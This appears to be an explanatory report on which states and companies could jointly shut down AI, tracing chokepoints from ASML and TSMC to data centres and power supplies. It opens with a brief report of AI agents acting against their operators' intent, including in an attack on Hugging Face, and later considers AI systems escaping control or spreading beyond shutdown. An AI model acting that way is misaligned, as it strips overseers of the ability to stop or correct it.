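# Who could order a coordinated international shutdown of AI

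## What a shutdown would have to stop, and who controls each part

A coordinated international shutdown of AI would stop the training or running of AI systems in several countries at once. No institution has the power to order one. The idea drew wide attention in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted in ways their operators had not intended, including in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* dates the public alarm to warnings from industry insiders in September. Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring developers to keep a way to switch off their own systems. Switching off every developer's systems is a different problem because they have many owners in many countries.

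A company can turn off its own servers. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), there is no single off switch beyond that, and strong AI systems run across many machines. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". The British government gave a similar reason for rejecting a proposed kill-switch power. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it argued that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

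A shutdown is conceivable because these systems share a few physical inputs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) states that a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Barnett has a policy agenda, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that argues for an international halt to frontier AI. But *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of market concentration that is not concerned with a halt, describes much the same bottlenecks.

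A stage of production or operation is a chokepoint when so few companies or states control it that one of them can block it. A holder is any company or state able to stop a particular asset. If several holders could together stop AI systems run by many different owners, they would have a collective off-switch. Any such arrangement must specify who may give the order, how soon it takes effect, what happens if someone refuses, and what prevents one party from acting alone.

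### From the lithography machine to the power supply

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, are made with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and one Dutch company, ASML, builds every EUV machine. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The machines go to chip factories, or fabs, and the most important company making advanced chips is TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC prints the processor and then joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this memory. An American designer, usually Nvidia, sells the finished product. The chip then goes into a server in a data centre, where it needs electricity to run. A cloud company may rent it out to an AI developer.

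Chipmaking also needs specialised design software, silicon wafers from Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, light-sensitive coatings from several Japanese firms and high-purity gases from Linde and Air Liquide, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Some of these suppliers could hold up production too, and so could China. By Akimitsu's figures, China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

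The table follows the chip along its main path. The market shares come from Akimitsu and are mostly for 2025, though the figure for Taiwan's fabs dates from a 2021 study. The times are rough inferences from how each stage works, and they run from the refusal until the item in the fourth column stops.

| Stage | Main companies | State with legal power | What stopping it stops | Rough time to effect |
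|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (100%) | Netherlands; the US also claims a say | New machines, and so new fab capacity; existing machines keep printing | A year or more |
| Fab | TSMC (Taiwan has about 92% of leading-edge logic) | Taiwan | New processors | Months, while work in progress runs out |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron (100% together, the largest about 57%) | South Korea; US for Micron | New accelerators, if all three stop | Months |
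| Packaging | TSMC (about 90%) | Taiwan | Finished accelerators | Weeks to months |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia (about 86% of accelerators) | US | Most deliveries to data centres | Weeks to months |
| Data centre | Cloud companies, AI developers, specialist operators | Host country | Everything running at that site | Minutes to hours once the operator acts |
| Cloud service | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (63% together) | US; host country for the buildings | Customers' access to rented computing power | Minutes to hours |
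| Power supply | Local utilities and grid operators | Host country | The site, unless it has its own power | Minutes on paper; hours to days with backup generators |

Stopping the parts in the first five rows would only cut off new chips. Chips that customers already have will keep running for years, whatever happens at ASML or TSMC. Stopping the parts in the last three rows would affect those chips quickly, but only at one site or one company at a time.

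Akimitsu adds that an upstream supplier's leverage over AI comes from refusing to ship rather than from raising prices. If an input accounts for 1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by about 1 per cent, which a buyer in this market would hardly notice. If the input does not arrive, the chip cannot be made. Refusing to ship is also the only kind of leverage a shutdown could use.

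### Ability, authority and willingness

None of the rows describes a working switch yet. A working switch requires someone with the technical ability to stop the asset and someone with the legal authority to order it stopped, and both must be willing to act. One of these conditions is often met without the others.

Engineers know how to disconnect a building from the grid, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly. In June 2026, the government had the authority to order a cutoff, but the company lacked the means to carry it out as ordered. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to *America's AI Kill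 Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so everyone lost access to the models.

The people with the technical ability to shut down an AI system are often not the ones a minister would think of calling. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible switches into "intervention levels". These run from the hardware and the building up to the software and the network connections through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with technical control over the switch and the ability to carry out a shutdown order. An intervention owner need not be the technology's developer, its owner or a regulator. For example, a utility can disconnect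 a data centre even though it did not build the model inside and has no public duty to judge whether the model is dangerous.

Every level also offers narrow and broad actions. At the infrastructure level, an operator can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. At the network level, an operator can block one address or cut the links among many. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that officials work out four things before issuing an order: where the incident comes from, what least disruptive intervention would end it, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. These questions are manageable for a single misused model, but a shutdown in several countries would mean identifying and reaching dozens of parties under several legal systems. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such switches, warns that even one developer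 trying to get another company's system stopped might need hours or days to find and persuade the right people.

Governments mostly have legal power over these assets but don't operate them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks companies and public bodies by their place in the flow of supplies. It finds chip and infrastructure firms such as TSMC upstream, and the US government and its agencies far downstream among the customers. The paper uses public data and describes its map as incomplete, but the ranking is consistent with the table, where in nearly every row a company would have to do the stopping and a state could at most compel it. Most assets therefore have two holders, and a plan that counts only states or only companies will miss half of them.

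Willingness may be the hardest of the three conditions. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is easy, because a shutdown costs the operator money and ground against its competitors. The same goes for states. Nautilus reports that the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI work, deal with this by separating the two problems. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for a halt, which governments would build beforehand, and whether anyone will have the political will to use it is a separate matter. (A halt is an internationally agreed stop to specified AI training, research or operation, short-term or lasting.)

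That separation is useful, but even with the infrastructure in place, someone must hold the recognised right to decide that a shutdown begins. This right, called trigger authority, is distinct from the ability to carry the shutdown out. Barnett and Scher name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities. The Chinese government would see an order from the US government alone as an attack on China's industry, whereas both countries have a veto in the Security Council.

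### Series and parallel

How many holders have to agree to a shutdown depends on how their assets connect. AI chip production is roughly a series of dependent steps, so stopping one step would stop all production. Data centres mostly operate independently of one another, so a shutdown would have to switch off every one.

Suppose that chipmaking machines, chip fabrication and memory each have a single supplier, and that the resulting chips are split equally among data centres in five countries. Any one of the three suppliers could stop the production of new chips by refusing to supply, but all five countries would have to switch off their data centres to stop the chips already running. If only four did, a fifth of the computing power would stay on, and the country hosting it would be the only one with AI at that scale.

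Some invented probabilities illustrate how much these two requirements differ in difficulty. Suppose each holder has a 70 per cent chance of acting on a call to stop, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three suppliers refuses to ship is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. The chance that all five hosts switch off is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Real governments would not decide independently. If four of them promised to switch off, the fifth might be persuaded to join, or might see how much it could gain by staying out.

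A holdout is a holder that never joins the agreement or refuses to act when the others do. Holdouts are the typical problem with the parallel part, though how serious a problem is open to dispute. Barnett thinks that diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a small number of non-complying states, but that the scheme fails if those states have enough hardware that nobody can track. On that view, the aim is to keep holdouts few and short of chips, which doesn't require unanimity but does require all the large hosts to agree.

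In the series part, the danger is instead that a single holder can stop its asset without anyone else's consent. This is one form of unilateral action (the other is to attack somebody else's asset). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sketches a moratorium on chip production that one party might impose alone as a last resort, and suggests that the possibility of this could push rivals towards an agreement. It could as easily push them to build their own machines and fabs so that nobody can cut off their supply, and each new independent supplier turns part of the series into a parallel.

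For that matter, some of it is parallel already. Whether one refusal really blocks a stage depends on how many suppliers the stage has, and here Akimitsu's measurements help. The study uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities apply to mergers. It squares each supplier's market share *s* and adds up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score. The result is one for EUV lithography, 1.2 for packaging (which scores 8,100), 2.4 for memory (4,174) and about seven for cloud services (1,410). ASML is therefore the lone supplier of EUV lithography, and TSMC is close to being one in packaging. If SK Hynix refused to ship memory, Samsung and Micron could carry on, so a complete stop at that stage would need all three.

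They could not make up the difference quickly, though. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the material footprint of AI video, cites supply-chain data for 2025 in which four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory. That leaves little spare supply for AI, and new plants take years to build. A refusal by one large memory maker would therefore sharply reduce the supply of new accelerators for a long time, but not end it. The same four designers took only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production, so a fab could stop making AI chips and still supply most of its other customers. Refusing would cost the fab less than closing, and is perhaps a little more likely.

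One supplier can cut off new chips, but the effect builds over months and years. Switching off data centres works within hours, so it is what people would want in an emergency, but nearly every large host has to join in. The usual answer is a standing agreement, in which the holders settle before an emergency who decides, on what evidence, and what each party must then do. This would spare them from negotiating during the emergency and give each host some reason to expect that the others will stop as well. It would not by itself remove the fifth country's gain from staying on. Barnett argues that states will accept prolonged restraint only if they can verify that their rivals are keeping to it, so the agreement would have to include some form of inspection.

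### What lies beyond the switch

Everything above concerns large computing sites, which are hard to hide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI accelerators) costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, so officials trying to halt training can find the sites involved.

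Once trained, a model can run on a single cluster of only a few GPUs. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fit on an ordinary hard drive, since even a leading openly published model comes to around one terabyte. No one has a method for proving to another state that every copy is gone. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that stay inside data centres. They are unsure whether it is technically possible to shut down a system that has spread across personal computers, and the measures they list for further study include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

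Jurisdiction also limits what a shutdown could reach. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reported in November 2026 that Helen Toner, CSET's director and a former OpenAI board member, said some AI systems may run on computing power outside US jurisdiction, or fully autonomously. An agreement among host countries could cover the systems outside US jurisdiction if the right ones signed it, but smaller models that people have already downloaded would keep running.

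## The Netherlands and the machines that make chips

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its advanced machines, so the company and the Dutch state both control this chokepoint. The United States also claims a say because the machines contain American parts. Since 2019, American officials have pressed the Dutch to keep more and more of ASML's equipment out of China, at first in private and lately in public. Although nobody involved was trying to switch off AI, the dispute shows how a state behaves when an ally wants it to close a chokepoint it controls, and how the targeted country can retaliate.

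### Why nobody else makes EUV machines

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Almost every known material absorbs this light (Fedasiuk and Torres, *The Lithography Loophole*, 2026), so the machine has to steer it with extremely precise mirrors. The mirrors, lasers and other parts are hard to make, but getting them to work together is harder. A machine has roughly 700,000 parts from about 5,000 suppliers, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). Each subsystem gives off heat and vibration that can disturb the others, and the tolerances are often smaller than an atom. ASML and its suppliers learned to manage this through decades of tests and failures, and they never wrote much of it down.

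A rival that bought or stole a machine could therefore copy some components but still be unable to build a competitive machine. In December 2025, Western media reported that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied. No evidence for the suspicion is public. Gilli and colleagues doubt that China would gain much from such a machine, because its toolmakers have not yet caught up with ASML's immersion DUV machines of the late 2000s. Analysts at the bank UBS also think it unlikely that China will match ASML's top machine this decade (The Next Web, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*).

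If ASML refused to supply EUV machines, nobody could replace it for years. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, is in the same position. Gilli and colleagues report that it has essentially the whole market for the equipment that coats wafers for EUV printing and develops them afterwards. Japan could therefore block production at almost the same point.

### Sales, spare parts and engineers

The Dutch government can stop ASML from selling new machines, supplying spare parts and software, and servicing machines on site. Some of these measures would affect a chipmaker much sooner than others.

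A ban on new sales is the slowest measure because it only stops a fab from expanding, and even that may take years if the customer expected the ban. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+.

Spare parts matter sooner, although it is hard to say when. ASML's *Customer Support* page states that the company keeps parts close to its customers' machines and fills more than 99 per cent of requests within 24 hours. Chipmakers therefore have little reason to hold large stocks of their own, so a cut-off would probably hurt as soon as a machine needed a part that the local warehouse had run out of. A Dutch export ban might not cover parts already stored abroad. Software is easier to withhold, but a machine could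 presumably run for some time on the version it has.

Withdrawing ASML's support engineers is probably the quickest way to stop EUV machines. The machines need continuous adjustment, so ASML keeps roughly 10,000 engineers inside its customers' fabs, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. Each trains for nearly a year before working unsupervised. Gilli and colleagues describe one who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose that would have stopped the machine at once if it had burst. There is no published figure for how long an EUV fab could run without these engineers, but weeks or months seem likelier than years. Evertiq's *ASML* relates a Bloomberg report that the company can also disable its EUV machines remotely. The table in the previous section gave a year or more for a stop at ASML because it counted only new machines, and withdrawing the engineers would shorten that considerably.

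DUV machines can run longer without servicing. Fedasiuk and Torres say they need specialised maintenance about every six months. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields (the share of usable chips on each wafer) would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. Both figures could be right if a fab can miss a service or two before yields fall. Neither comes from a real cut-off, because ASML has never withdrawn from a whole country's fabs.

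A servicing ban might also become less effective over time. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites a pseudonymous lithography veteran who expects the unserviced machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a would-be Chinese rival to ASML. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. If that worked, the ban would do most of its damage in the first few years.

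### From EUV to DUV

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, adds that the US government could not forbid the sale because the machine contained too little American content. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, instead took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

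This completely stopped new EUV machines from reaching China. It depended on one licence and one supplier, and China could not buy the machines elsewhere. China could still make AI chips, though, because ASML could still sell DUV machines there. The better DUV machines use immersion, a layer of water between the lens and the silicon that sharpens the image. A single exposure is still too coarse for an advanced chip, so SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, exposes the most critical layers two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. By 2022 it was selling chips of the 7-nanometre generation without owning an EUV machine.

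The method is expensive. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent, so a fab needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of chips. The additional exposures add to the cost. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue for tighter controls. They estimate that SMIC's next generation, at 5 nanometres, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent. They put China's current capacity at only 1 or 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's, but expect China's existing DUV machines to print the 1.6 million logic dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into packaged accelerators) that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, wants for 2026. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers could not shrink their chips any further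 with the tools they have.

If ASML stopped supplying and servicing EUV machines now, TSMC's most advanced production would decline while SMIC's continued. China would then have one of the few working sources of AI chips. A shutdown that started at ASML would therefore have to cover DUV machines, including the 340 or more that Chinese fabs are thought to own. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of immersion DUV shipments at 90 per cent. Nikon, of Japan, makes most of the rest, so the Japanese government would have to take part too.

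### Why three countries acted outside Wassenaar

Countries usually coordinate export controls of this kind through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and each applies the lists through its own laws. The arrangement works by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry. Russia is a member, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the others could hardly expect it to approve controls designed by the United States and its allies. An action's quorum is the minimum number k of its n holders who must consent to it, and under a consensus rule k equals n.

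A smaller group could act without Russia. At a meeting in Washington in January 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed informally to restrict sales of certain lithography machines to China. Leaving out the other 39 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did little to weaken the restrictions, because these three countries make most of the important chipmaking equipment.

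Even so, the three governments did not impose the same controls at the same time. Japan covered a broader range of equipment. The Netherlands began requiring licences for its more advanced DUV machines in 2023, but left the licensing of some older immersion models to the United States until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese firms had about two years to stock up before the rules tightened. As a result, China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Any halt that governments announce well before it starts would also give chipmakers time to stock up.

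Servicing was harder to agree on than sales. In April 2024, Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government to end maintenance of sensitive machines that Chinese companies had bought before the Dutch controls began. Evertiq, an electronics trade site, reported that the government was considering letting ASML's licences for repairs and spare parts expire. It evidently did not let them all expire, since ASML was still maintaining machines in China in 2026.

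### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require American officials, within 60 days of the bill becoming law, to list the equipment and foreign facilities it covers. Meanwhile, they would negotiate with the countries that make such equipment. By day 150, they would have to certify to Congress that all these countries had matched the American controls, or name those that had not. The United States would then impose its own controls on equipment from the named countries. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and only for an ally taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

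The bill covers every immersion DUV machine, however old. Its definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training as well as repairs. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run are exempt. If an ally later adopts matching controls, the US government may lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has relaxed its rules.

To control machines built in Veldhoven, the United States would use its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. American export law normally ignores foreign products with only a small share of American content. The House text lowers that threshold to zero. It also covers any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, so few modern machines would be exempt. *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt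 ASML zich zorgen*, an explainer by the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant, notes that this would not overrule Dutch law. ASML could still obtain a Dutch licence, but that licence would no longer be enough.

ASML would find it hard to ignore such an order because Cymer, in California, makes light sources for its machines. The bill would also let officials restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components, so the United States could use its control over those components to control ASML's machines. It already does this on a small scale. In 2024, ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, told Reuters that the company could service certain restricted machines in China "but not with U.S. content", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

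By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened one provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The original text called for a policy of refusing permission. The Senate's version gives allies 150 days plus the 90-day extension, while amuse on X reports 240 days for the version that the House committee approved.

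### The Dutch refusal

The bill's sponsors argue that they are protecting a shared interest. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. The sponsors also make the usual complaint that holdouts gain an unfair advantage. American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, so when they withdraw from a Chinese fab, a Dutch or Japanese company can take the order, and China gets its machines anyway. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, promises a "level playing field".

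The Dutch government objects to another country setting limits on Dutch sales to China, though it does not defend unlimited sales. In June 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that export controls work best "when countries cooperate out of conviction" (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November, the foreign ministry called the US bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later, the Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026).

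Money plays a part too. Sjoerdsma said the matter concerns the core of the Dutch economy and its earning capacity. NL Times reports that ASML's income from China over the previous three years was €27 billion. China provided 29.1 per cent of the company's sales in 2025, and ASML forecasts about 20 per cent for 2026.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, because he estimates that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Some evidence supports his view. Hindustan Times cites Bernstein's estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while controls were tightening. But Chinese firms are furthest behind in lithography, and Beijing would want its own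 machines whatever the Dutch did. Dassen is probably right that the restrictions speed up Chinese development, but they could still hold back Chinese chipmaking for several years before any replacement arrives.

The European Union has taken the Dutch side. TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, a Lithuanian news report, quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that allies should coordinate their controls and not impose them on one another. A French minister promised that the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. One possible response is the Blocking Statute, a 1996 EU law that forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses. The European Commission could move to add the MATCH Act to the annex. However, the statute has a poor record. When the United States restored its sanctions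 on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway because they needed the American market more.

China has similar rules. IO+ reports that in 2026 it adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the EU also used its statute, ASML would break American law by servicing a machine in China, and Chinese and European law by refusing to. Beijing, which has called the curbs "technological terrorism", could also restrict exports of critical raw materials, as it has done before.

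Supporters and opponents of the bill disagree about whether an automatic threat makes agreement more likely. Under the bill, the United States closes the gaps itself if its allies don't match American controls. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says in the sponsors' press release that this simple rule is how to "turn a theoretical chokepoint into a real one". If the Dutch believe that American controls will follow automatically, they may prefer to write their own. The newsletter amuse on X replies that a deadline makes the threat more believable but also makes offers less believable. Suppose the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, offered to stop servicing the most capable machines at several Chinese plants immediately, in return for case-by-case licences elsewhere. The president might prefer this to a broader ban that takes longer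 to work, but the law might not let him accept it. The newsletter is partisan, but it identifies a real problem for any standing agreement. Parties need to know that the others will act, and a rule strict enough to assure them may exclude a faster or better response.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government had recently experienced Chinese retaliation when it faced the MATCH Act. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips in huge numbers for cars and household electronics. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies in an emergency. He feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. His order allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year, but left Wingtech as the owner.

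Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends most of them to China for cutting and packaging. On 4 October, China's commerce ministry barred exports from the Chinese plants. The chips cost very little, but a carmaker can't finish a car without them, and approving a substitute takes months. By the end of October, Honda had cut production in North America and other manufacturers were warning of stoppages.

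China and the United States negotiated a way to end the dispute. Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reports that Beijing agreed in late October to resume the exports, after talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. In the same negotiations, according to amuse on X, Trump suspended for a year a rule that extended American controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. A Dutch court's separate decision to remove Nexperia's Chinese chief executive stayed in force.

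Karremans had a clear legal power to act without anyone's consent. But his authority ended at the Dutch border, and the chips had to pass through factories in China. Each stage depended on the one before, so China could stop production with one order.

The speed of the two countries' measures matters as much as their strength. China's export ban affected car factories within four weeks, whereas a Dutch ban on servicing DUV machines would take perhaps a year or more to reduce China's output of AI chips. A government that imposes a slow-acting restriction can therefore expect its opponent to respond with a fast-acting one, and its own industries will press it to give way long before its restriction has much effect. The Netherlands alone could probably not sustain a cut-off long enough for it to work.

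The United States is better placed to act alone, and the MATCH Act would let it do so even if the Dutch refused. It would still depend on the Netherlands, a reluctant partner, because Dutch officials license the exports and know the company. According to amuse on X, Sjoerdsma has already announced that he would ask the American administration not to enforce the law.

Both disputes arose from measures aimed at China. China would have less reason to retaliate against a halt that it had agreed to and that also stopped American AI development. The Dutch would still have to give up a large part of ASML's business, and would want others to give up something comparable. Dutch critics already complain about Washington allowing Nvidia to keep selling advanced chips in China, in return for a quarter of the proceeds, while it was asking ASML to forgo sales there.

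## Taiwan, South Korea and the production of AI chips

Most of ASML's EUV machines are now in Taiwan and South Korea, in factories run by TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung. The South Korean government could cut off most of the world's new AI chips within months, and Taiwan's could cut off nearly all of them. But Taiwan is hard to bring into an agreement because most countries do not recognise it as a state. A production stop would also leave existing chips running, so its value depends on how long those chips last.

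### Who makes the chips

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of all contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent. These figures include cheap chips for cars and household goods. For advanced chips alone, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts TSMC's share at about 90 per cent. It adds that nearly all leading-edge AI chips still come from TSMC, mainly from its plants in Taiwan. The main exception is Huawei, whose separate Chinese supply chain produced about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

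New American fabs have barely changed this. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024 and printed its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Arizona's share of advanced production is probably still small, but the available figures don't measure it. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's share of the whole contract market rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, which includes production at all its plants. TSMC's second-quarter results (2026) divide wafer revenue by chip generation, which doesn't show where the wafers were made.

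TSMC also has competitors in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market before TSMC did. But Intel's was a laptop processor and Samsung's was a phone processor, and neither company makes nearly as many AI accelerators as TSMC.

SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent. Although the market is now split more evenly between companies, it is more concentrated by country because the two Korean firms' combined share rose from 79 to 83 per cent. If each country counts as one supplier, the concentration index from the first section is about 7,200, equivalent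 to 1.4 equal-sized suppliers. Micron's main plants for this memory are in Taiwan and Japan, so Taiwan's government has some leverage over Micron too.

Taiwan could stop production without South Korea's help. If Taiwan refused to take part, South Korea could still remove about five-sixths of the memory.

### Export bans and production stops

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Finished chips would therefore keep coming out for about four months if Taiwan's government ordered TSMC to stop starting new wafers, or for up to two months if it ordered the packaging lines to stop. An export ban would stop shipments abroad the same day, and customs officers could enforce it without entering a fab, but someone would have to guard the finished chips that accumulated in Taiwan.

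Taiwan could already halt chip exports under its Foreign Trade Act, which lets the economics ministry suspend exports of particular goods in a war or disaster, for national security, or where treaties, agreements or international cooperation require it. International cooperation would be the natural ground for a coordinated halt, because the ministry would not have to show that Taiwan itself was in danger. The ministry has used its powers over chips cautiously. In September 2025, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over Taiwan's office in Pretoria, but suspended the limits two days later.

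The act covers trade, so stopping production inside Taiwan would probably require an emergency decree. The president can issue one with the cabinet's approval but must submit it to the legislature within ten days. The decree lapses if the legislature rejects it, and the opposition has controlled the legislature since 2024.

South Korea has similar powers. Its own Foreign Trade Act allows the trade minister to restrict exports in wartime, or to meet treaty obligations on international peace and security. The president can also issue emergency economic orders when there is no time to convene the National Assembly, but the assembly must then approve them. The assembly can act within hours, as it did in December 2024 when it voted down President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, a different emergency power.

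None of these laws mentions AI, and a chipmaker could argue in court that a warning about an AI system does not meet their conditions. But neither government needs another country's consent to use the laws.

### What a stop would cost

The cost is more likely than the law to hold either government back. TSMC's revenue was about $40 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take in $160 billion a year, equal to roughly a sixth of Taiwan's annual output, though this somewhat overstates its contribution because it buys materials and machines abroad. If TSMC stopped all production, there would soon be few new phones, laptops or servers worldwide, and a global recession would be likely.

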